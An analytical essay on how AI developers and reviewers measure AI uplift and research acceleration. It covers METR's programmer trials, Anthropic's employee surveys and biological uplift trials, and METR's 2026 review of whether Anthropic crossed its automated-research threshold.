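California's problem could recur if a regulator published one standard success rate for people working without a model. Suppose that rate is 10%, averaged over many tasks. A developer tests its model on a harder task, where people succeed 4% of the time without it and 12% with it. The model triples their success rate, but dividing 12% by the standard rate gives an uplift of only 1.2 times. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require developers to test similar groups of people, with and without the model,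 on the same tasks.

Measurement errors would also favour the AI developer. Noisy satellite data made good projects look useless in the forest dispute, and noisy scoring in an uplift trial similarly makes a helpful model look harmless. Suppose people truly succeed 10% of the time without a model and 30% with it, but the scorer recognises only 80% of successes and counts 10% of failures as successes. The measured rates are 17% and 31%, so a true uplift of 3 is measured as about 1.8, below a threshold of 2.

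## Can AI developers measure their own uplift and speed-up accurately?

An AI developer with no stake in the answer could still get it wrong. Much of the evidence on AI research acceleration comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and METR has tested how accurately people can answer.

### The 2025 trial of experienced programmers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. Programmers who were allowed AI mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks,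 they had to avoid generative AI but could still use search engines, some of which run partly on AI.

The programmers worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The trial measured

$$\text{change in time} = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
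|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI slowed the programmers down by 19%, but they finished the study believing that it had sped them up. The slowdown estimate is now dated because the study used early-2025 tools. The programmers also already knew their code very well, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%.

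The misperception is more relevant to AI developers' estimates. The programmers reported their own working times in both conditions, so self-reporting alone doesn't explain the mistake. They could record how long a task took but misjudged how long it would have taken otherwise. A company asks its staff for the same kind of judgement when it surveys them about how much AI speeds up their work.

### When people refuse to work without AI

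METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the timings alone don't establish that AI helped. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than these figures suggest, because programmers had become reluctant to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people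 less willing to work without AI.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five would take nine hours each and five would take three, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the programmer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI would speed up most, the remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 48 with it, so the trial measures a saving of only 20%. As AI becomes more useful, people will withhold more tasks and the trial will miss more of its effect.

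Programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, or to work on something else while an agent finished, so they struggled to say how many hours a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models do cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. An AI company could avoid the refusals by ordering some of its staff to work without AI, but it would lose more work by doing so as models improved.

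METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Each was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

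This removes the main reason for refusing, but the baseline is now another AI model. To find Fable 5's speed-up over no AI, METR would have to multiply 1.8 by Opus 4.6's speed-up over no AI, and measuring that brings back the original problem. The task also has a clear numerical score, so an agent can keep trying changes until the script runs faster, while deciding which research question to pursue gives no such feedback.

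### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous ability. In that month's risk report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes how the survey worked.

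The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If sixteen employees had all put it at 45%, their views would have been alarming, but their survey answers would have looked reassuring.

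Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected the company to correct this.

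METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up on only the high answers can distort a survey even without pressure. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answer too high and three too low. If the company speaks only to the three who answered too high, it corrects their mistakes but leaves the low answers uncorrected, so the overall result is too low.

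The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level it was meant to help rule in or out, and the label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR called the framing and the small sample minor issues and the coarse answer options a significant one. That ranking seems right, because the form gave employees no way to report a 1% chance, however many of them answered.

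The survey also asked about replacing a researcher, but AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced anyone. METR's example is AI that runs and analyses all the experiments while people still choose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but its survey could easily have produced the same result if the conclusion had been wrong.

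Most of the flaws would be easy to fix. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option for probabilities below 1% or a space to enter any percentage. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic reported a Slack poll of 130 people. The larger poll addresses the sample size, but employees still have to judge what would have happened without AI.

### Faster work and more valuable work

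METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

These answers can differ because people take on different work when AI makes some of it faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. With AI, the same experiments take 30 hours, and the researcher uses the other ten to build charts that would have taken 70 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 110 hours without AI, a speed-up of 2.75 times. But if the charts are only as useful as four hours of the original experiments, the researcher produces 1.1 times as much value. The increase in value is much closer to what a developer needs to know to estimate AI research acceleration.

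Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

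In another exercise, METR (2026) used records of seven technical employees' sessions with a coding agent to estimate how much time the agent had saved them. The estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they used it for. METR treated this as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't make a person ten times as productive.

Anthropic's staff have reported even larger gains. In late 2025, a small group of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median figure of 2 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that a year later, staff were informally reporting about 12 times from the company's internal models. Much of the increase may be real, since the models had improved a great deal. But because the later figure is informal, it is unclear whether staff meant speed or value, or which tasks they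 had in mind.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests why speed and value might differ at Anthropic. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

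### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of AI progress, so a developer has to convert any estimate of how much faster individual researchers work into an effect on that rate. Cotra worked in the other direction, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and asking how much faster the researchers must be working to produce that result.

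The first step separates computing power from better algorithms, as in Anthropic's 81-times example. Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and $f$ the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling overall progress requires

$$(1 - s) + sf = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 is a reasonable range for $f$ but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

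Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so the second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. With labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$:

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto L^{a} C^{1-a}$$

If $C$ stays on its usual path, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of $f$ takes $f^{1/a}$ times as much labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so $a$ is one-half and the speed-up takes $f^2$ times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.

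The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the table, only the middle column uses Cotra's value.

| Speed-up in algorithms | Labour matters more ($a = 0.7$) | Equal ($a = 0.5$) | Experiments matter more ($a = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times | 21 times |
| 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. After several months, the required increase might be about 10 times, although Cotra stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

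Cotra notes that this estimate of 10 times is surprisingly close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, because other reasonable assumptions would have given a very different number. The two figures may also measure different things, since Cotra's covers everything researchers do, including thinking and talking to colleagues, while the staff may have mainly considered the work they give to agents.

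A company that had only its staff's reports would have to do the calculation forwards. If it leaves out the last step and assumes that algorithms account for half of normal progress, a 12-fold increase in labour makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast (√12) and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. But if the staff have overestimated by a factor of two, the true increase in labour is 6-fold and overall progress is only 1.7 times as fast. The conversion shrinks their error, but the error is still large enough to move the estimate from below a doubling to above it.

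### What eight times as much code implies

Code is easier to count than value. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI helped with nothing else, the same kind of formula gives

$$\text{increase in research labour} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

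Under the assumptions above, this makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. The figure from the staff's reports was 2.2 times, but those reports came several months later, when Anthropic had better models.

The calculation assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. AI tends to write longer code, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If half the code that Anthropic now adds is padding, useful code has increased only fourfold, labour has increased twofold, and overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. But AI surely also helps with some work outside coding, such as reading papers and planning experiments, which would raise the estimate.

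People also disagree about the extent to which writing more code can make up for limits elsewhere. Suppose every project needed code and human thought in fixed proportions, and researchers had spent half their time on each. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could only double the time they spent thinking, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code could mean that researchers have found ways to substitute code for other work, for example by testing many ideas instead of reasoning carefully about a few. It could also mean that much of the code is of little use, because people build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. We can't distinguish these explanations by counting lines, but Anthropic could test the second by sampling its new code and checking how much of it anyone used in later research.

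### Uplift trials for biological misuse

Trials can measure uplift more directly, because a developer can compare people with and without a model on the same task. In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave small groups of participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use ordinary internet resources, while another group could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards. The control group's plans scored 25% on average, and the assisted group's scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

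Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. It reported a margin of 13 points on each group's score, and if the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been 2.9, above the 2.8 limit. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out a dangerous level of help and applied stronger safeguards.

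A written plan is also a weak proxy for practical skill. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested 153 novices on a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference of roughly one person.

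The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later statistical analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7, which would mean AI made novices less successful, to 2.6. Even an expensive trial with over 150 people could not show whether uplift was above or below 2.

It will be harder to keep the control group free of AI help in future trials. A group that has "only the internet" may now see AI-written answers at the top of its search results or read websites that people wrote with AI. Suppose people succeed 12% of the time without AI and 36% of the time with it, so the true uplift is a factor of 3. If a quarter of the control group effectively gets AI's full help, the group's success rate rises to 18% and the measured uplift falls to a factor of 2.

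That lower figure is the right one for some purposes. A developer measuring its model's marginal risk should let the control group use whatever people can already get. But Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons is the best AI of 2023, and OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021. Anthropic could give its control group a preserved 2023 model and block newer ones, much like METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. OpenAI's control group would be harder to assemble, because it would need people who had learned nothing from chatbots.

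### Random error and bias

A larger sample reduces random error. In a survey of 349 people, the random error in the average is about 4.7 times smaller than in a similar survey of 16 (√(349/16)). But if everyone overestimates AI's help by 40 percentage points, both surveys will be 40 points too high on average, even though the larger one will look more precise.

Even this kind of bias doesn't necessarily favour the developer. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which would push an estimate of research acceleration up, towards a threshold that the company may prefer not to cross. Trials push the estimate down if they leave out the tasks where AI helps most, or if the control group has had some help from AI.

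In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, though, the coarse options, the wording, the one-sided follow-up and the miscounted answer all made the model look less capable, which favoured the company. Four independent mistakes, each equally likely to go either way, would all favour the company only one time in sixteen. These mistakes were probably not independent, since people who expected a low answer could have made all four without noticing. Anthropic also disclosed the five initial answers and shared the questions with METR, which a company trying to deceive its reviewer would not normally do.

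Random error can also favour the developer, depending on what happens when the result is unclear. In 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in response to an ambiguous uplift trial, so the uncertainty counted against the company. Its research threshold has the opposite effect, because it applies only if the company observes or expects a doubling. An inconclusive measurement leaves Anthropic's obligations unchanged, so the company has less reason to pay for a better one.

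## Can an outside reviewer correct the estimate? Anthropic and METR in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic repeatedly estimated how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR gradually gained enough access to check those estimates. By August, Anthropic's estimate was just below a factor of 2. The company's threshold for automated research applies at 2, so small choices about evidence and wording could decide whether the estimate reached it.

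### April: a jump credited to people

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was a much larger advance than the company's previous few models. Anthropic tracks general ability with the AECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimated acceleration in AECI growth depended on where the new trend began. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

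Both figures are near or well above a doubling, so the cause of the jump mattered. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that the weaker AI models available at the time had not helped much. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would have revealed its research. It gave outside reviewers some more detail.

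The explanation was plausible. Much of the research behind a model takes place before its release, when the AI available to help is less capable. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, as one would expect after a one-off discovery. But the interviews asked researchers to judge how their own discovery would have gone without AI. The researchers might have understated AI's help because they wanted the credit, or overstated it, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

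Anthropic's other argument started from a poll in which 130 employees put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4 times, on average. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. Outsiders doubted both figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted the 4 times figure to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and considered that very unlikely. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that progress would double with a gain in researchers' productivity of only about 3.5 times.

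Suppose a productivity gain of $u$ multiplies overall progress by $u^e$. The two estimates of the gain needed to double progress then imply very different values of $e$.

| | Gain needed to double progress | Implied $e$ | Effect of a 4-times gain on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | About 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| METR note, July | About 3.5 times | 0.55 | 2.2 times |

The same poll result therefore puts Anthropic either well below a doubling or slightly above one, depending on how one assumes productivity turns into progress. A larger or better-worded poll would not have settled the disagreement over that assumption.

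### August: two versions of one estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of July 15, including an unreleased one it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research but was not slowing development broadly. In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

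*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the private version. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as roughly 2 rather than less than 2.

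METR was right about the wording. The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so an auditor checking it against the private report would have found no false number. But readers could not tell whether the company meant 1.3 or 1.97, or that it considered a figure above 2 plausible. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Concern about competitors is also a weak reason for leaving out the doubt, since knowing that Anthropic's estimate might be slightly low would not help a rival build a better model.

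In Anthropic's defence, it wrote the doubt down and gave it to METR. The threshold also requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling, so finding one merely plausible doesn't meet it. The omission therefore affected readers' beliefs more than Anthropic's obligations.

The public report contained other signs of acceleration. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, pointed out that Anthropic showed its models' abilities growing faster than a straight line but said they had not met its definition of a doubling. Both can be true because growth can speed up by less than a factor of 2.

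Model 2's apparent progress depended heavily on the measure used. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the model scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had not bothered to give an internal research model many general skills. If so, the AECI may understate progress in the models that matter most for speeding up research.

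Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested an external review of the report but, as Mowshowitz observed, had not. Anthropic's policy did not require a review either, because the company had concluded that it was below the threshold. METR could examine the private version because Anthropic chose to let it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began its investigation on August 12. Reviewers usually have much less to work with, as a smaller evaluation that METR published on September 1 shows. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could then edit it.

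The investigation of research acceleration lasted until October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and the number of interviews at about fifteen. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model, but could refuse individual requests. METR worked from the company's records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

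The dates on which models became available to most employees were particularly useful because they let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The internal models make it hard to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Someone looking only at public models could argue this, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 times in an earlier system card to 1.9.

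On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. In the main analysis of the AECI, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

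The result was higher than some of the best-informed outsiders had expected. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the reviewers reached the result because they expected it.

### How the same test results give 1.1 or 2.9

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or how to build the index, both of which matter a great deal. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

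Difficulty matters because ability has no natural unit. A model that solves harder problems is better, but we don't know by how many points. In the invented example below, a company releases three models a year apart. Their test results are the same in every row, and only the assumption about the hardest tasks changes.

| Assumption about the hardest tasks | First model | Second model | Third model | Gain in second year ÷ gain in first |
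|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harder than the rest | 100 | 110 | 121 | 1.1 |
| Much harder | 100 | 110 | 129 | 1.9 |
| Extremely hard | 100 | 110 | 139 | 2.9 |

The third model is the best in every row, so we can't tell from the ranking which assumption is right. But a ranking isn't enough to apply a threshold for the rate of progress, which requires comparing the sizes of two gains.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny summarises METR's two explanations. The AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case less of the improvement is recent and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic and 1.4 too low. An outsider could test the second explanation by giving several companies' models tasks that none of the developers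 had seen.

Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger. For example, a current rise of 28.5 points a year would be 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15 points, but only 1.5 times a pace of 19. Epoch AI had similar difficulty with public data on the whole industry. Several kinds of accelerating trend fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

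In reaching its conclusion, METR considered both the AECI and evidence that readers cannot see, which may well justify more confidence than the public numbers do. On the public evidence, it is fairly safe to say that Anthropic's progress sped up, but not that it doubled.

### How METR arrived at 80%

A faster pace doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview better than one might expect. By October 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the remaining speed-up.

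METR reached the 80% by subjective judgement, not a formula, and described it as substantially uncertain. Cotra notes that the reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

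The 12-times speed-up that staff reported was the average in informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If the number were right, it would mean a 1.6-times increase in progress under Anthropic's April conversion, or an almost 4-times increase under METR's July guess. METR's estimate of the overall pace lies between the two.

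Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR could only list the kinds of information behind much of its assessment, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this claim, one of the most important in the assessment, on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

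METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". So the acceleration so far seems to come mainly from people working with AI.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In a securities filing in early November, before METR published, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 5, METR judged it plausible that the models from July had already crossed it. The next day Cotra, who had not taken part in METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, argued that the threshold had already been crossed. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current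 models".

Cotra summarised the threshold as two conditions. Progress must be at least twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that automated research is responsible, rather than more computing power or other inputs. METR's central findings roughly satisfy both. But the July policy also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and METR's 80% figure makes that test harder to meet.

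Set the old pace at 1 and call the current pace $r$. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, the other 20% would have happened anyway, so:

$$\text{pace without AI} = 1 + 0.2(r - 1)$$

| Current pace ($r$) | Pace without AI | AI's effect | Twice both comparison rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times | No |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 times | No |
| 2.7 | 1.34 | 2.0 times | Yes, just |
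| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 times | Yes |

Taken literally, METR's central figures therefore put Anthropic below the threshold, and its August claim that AI's effect was less than a factor of 2 looks reasonable. To reach the threshold, the current pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one, which is within the range METR said would not surprise it.

A good reply in Cotra's favor is that discoveries get harder to make, so without AI Anthropic might have fallen below its old pace. A doubling of the old pace would then be enough, and AI would be responsible for more than 100% of the acceleration. METR's guess of 80% implies otherwise, but it is far too rough to settle the matter. All of this also assumes that March 2024 to October 2025 is the right historical period, but the policy specifies the fastest sustained pace, which may have been higher than the pace in that period.

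So Anthropic, METR and Cotra could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic avoided most of this difficulty in its November 10 announcement, because its policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. If Anthropic expects its next models to bring its progress to three times the old pace, it meets even the stricter reading. But it did not concede in the announcement that the models in the August report had crossed the threshold.

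Using expectations makes sense for an early warning, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. It also gives Anthropic considerable control over the date. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted the details, so the public can't check whether a doubling first became the expected outcome in November or in July.

### What each answer was worth to Anthropic

In August, Anthropic's estimate was below 2, so its promises about delay did not apply and an external review was not mandatory. Anthropic still chose to have METR examine its research, which counts against the idea that it gave a low figure to avoid scrutiny. But a voluntary review is easier on a company than a mandatory one because the company can limit its scope. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR,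 which had not yet reached a conclusion on this, disclosed the change.

By November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might pay more for a company whose models help build better models. Anthropic's lawyers also had reason to disclose the threshold, because leaving out a material risk could expose the company to lawsuits. Either motive could push the estimate up. Better evidence could too, since Anthropic had newer models by then and had worked with METR for eleven weeks. The first filing came before METR's publication, so publication can't have caused it, although METR's findings might have influenced it privately.

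Anthropic had something to gain from answering "not yet" in August and "yes" in November. But the evidence doesn't establish that it changed its answer to suit its audience, because outsiders cannot separate the company's motives from real changes in its research.

The admission also required fairly little of Anthropic, because its promises about delay depend on clear evidence about its competitors, which it may not have. We can therefore learn little from this case about whether a company would admit to crossing a threshold that forced it to stop for a year.

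Mowshowitz had predicted in August that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another frontier developer would change the threshold or find some way to ignore the crossing. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, Mowshowitz expected the company to treat it as having crossed. Anthropic did acknowledge the crossing in November, so the first, more cynical half of the prediction has not come true in this case. But Anthropic had rewritten the test in July, and under the simpler April rule it might have had to acknowledge the crossing sooner.

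Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep the evidence secret whichever answer it gave, but it also had a serious safety argument. If METR had published which stages of research AI helped most and which bottlenecks remained, a rival could have moved its staff and computing power accordingly. The review would then have sped up the dangerous race it was meant to warn the public about. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping, according to the Associated Press report that Brinsa cites.

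The same argument doesn't justify secrecy towards the UK parliamentary committee whose chair asked for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused the request in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and described the redactions as a trade-off that it continues to assess. It also pointed to Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, but legislators would struggle to set such a limit without knowing how Anthropic measures its own speed. Anthropic did not offer the committee a restricted briefing. Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

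### What the review changed

METR's clearest achievement was correcting the public impression left in August. Readers learned that Anthropic's private estimate was almost exactly at its threshold and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. They also got a second estimate from people who had seen the data. Before November, an outsider who suspected that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant "very nearly 2" could not show it.

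METR also distinguished what it could measure from what it could only judge. It reported the acceleration in benchmark scores with a number, an interval and a list of alternative methods, and openly presented AI's share of that acceleration as a guess. This is more informative than Anthropic's April statement, which expressed confidence in a judgement about what caused a jump.

News coverage lost some of this precision. The Associated Press account in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes the central estimate, but readers who see only that figure will not know that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 or 2.9.

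The correction came late, as METR published its review 113 days after the date that the August report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months. The company can also keep building on models while reviewers are still assessing their risks, so a review that would be quick in tax or banking may be too slow here.

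METR could not discover how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Eleven weeks of access produced better data on the actual pace, but METR still had to compare that pace with a past period and judge what else had changed since. METR also could not decide the consequences. It thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's obligations did not change until the company made its own announcement, on different grounds.

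Anthropic and METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR's earlier review, of the February report, had similarly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but found that the published evidence did not support it. In both cases Anthropic seems to have judged the risk correctly but been too reassuring about the measurement. This is a better record than that of the over-credited forest projects, but it rests on only two reviews by one organisation.

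### Could a second team repeat it?

With Anthropic's cooperation, a second team could easily repeat part of the work. It could take the same benchmark scores and internal release dates, build its own index and estimate the change in pace. Its estimate would probably fall between 1.1 and 2.9, depending heavily on its method. For this to be a real test, the team should choose that method before seeing the scores. Without the internal data, a second team would have to rely on public models and could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump in April and no lasting acceleration.

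The 80% estimate is harder to check. Another team could hold its own interviews, but the employees have now read METR's conclusions, and their answers may shift towards them. It would be more useful to compare two groups of reviewers who saw the same private evidence and estimated AI's share separately. If one group said 80% and the other 40%, readers would learn more about the uncertainty than they do from METR calling it substantial. METR's own team disagreed about the overall pace, and METR could have published each member's estimate without revealing anything about Anthropic's research methods.

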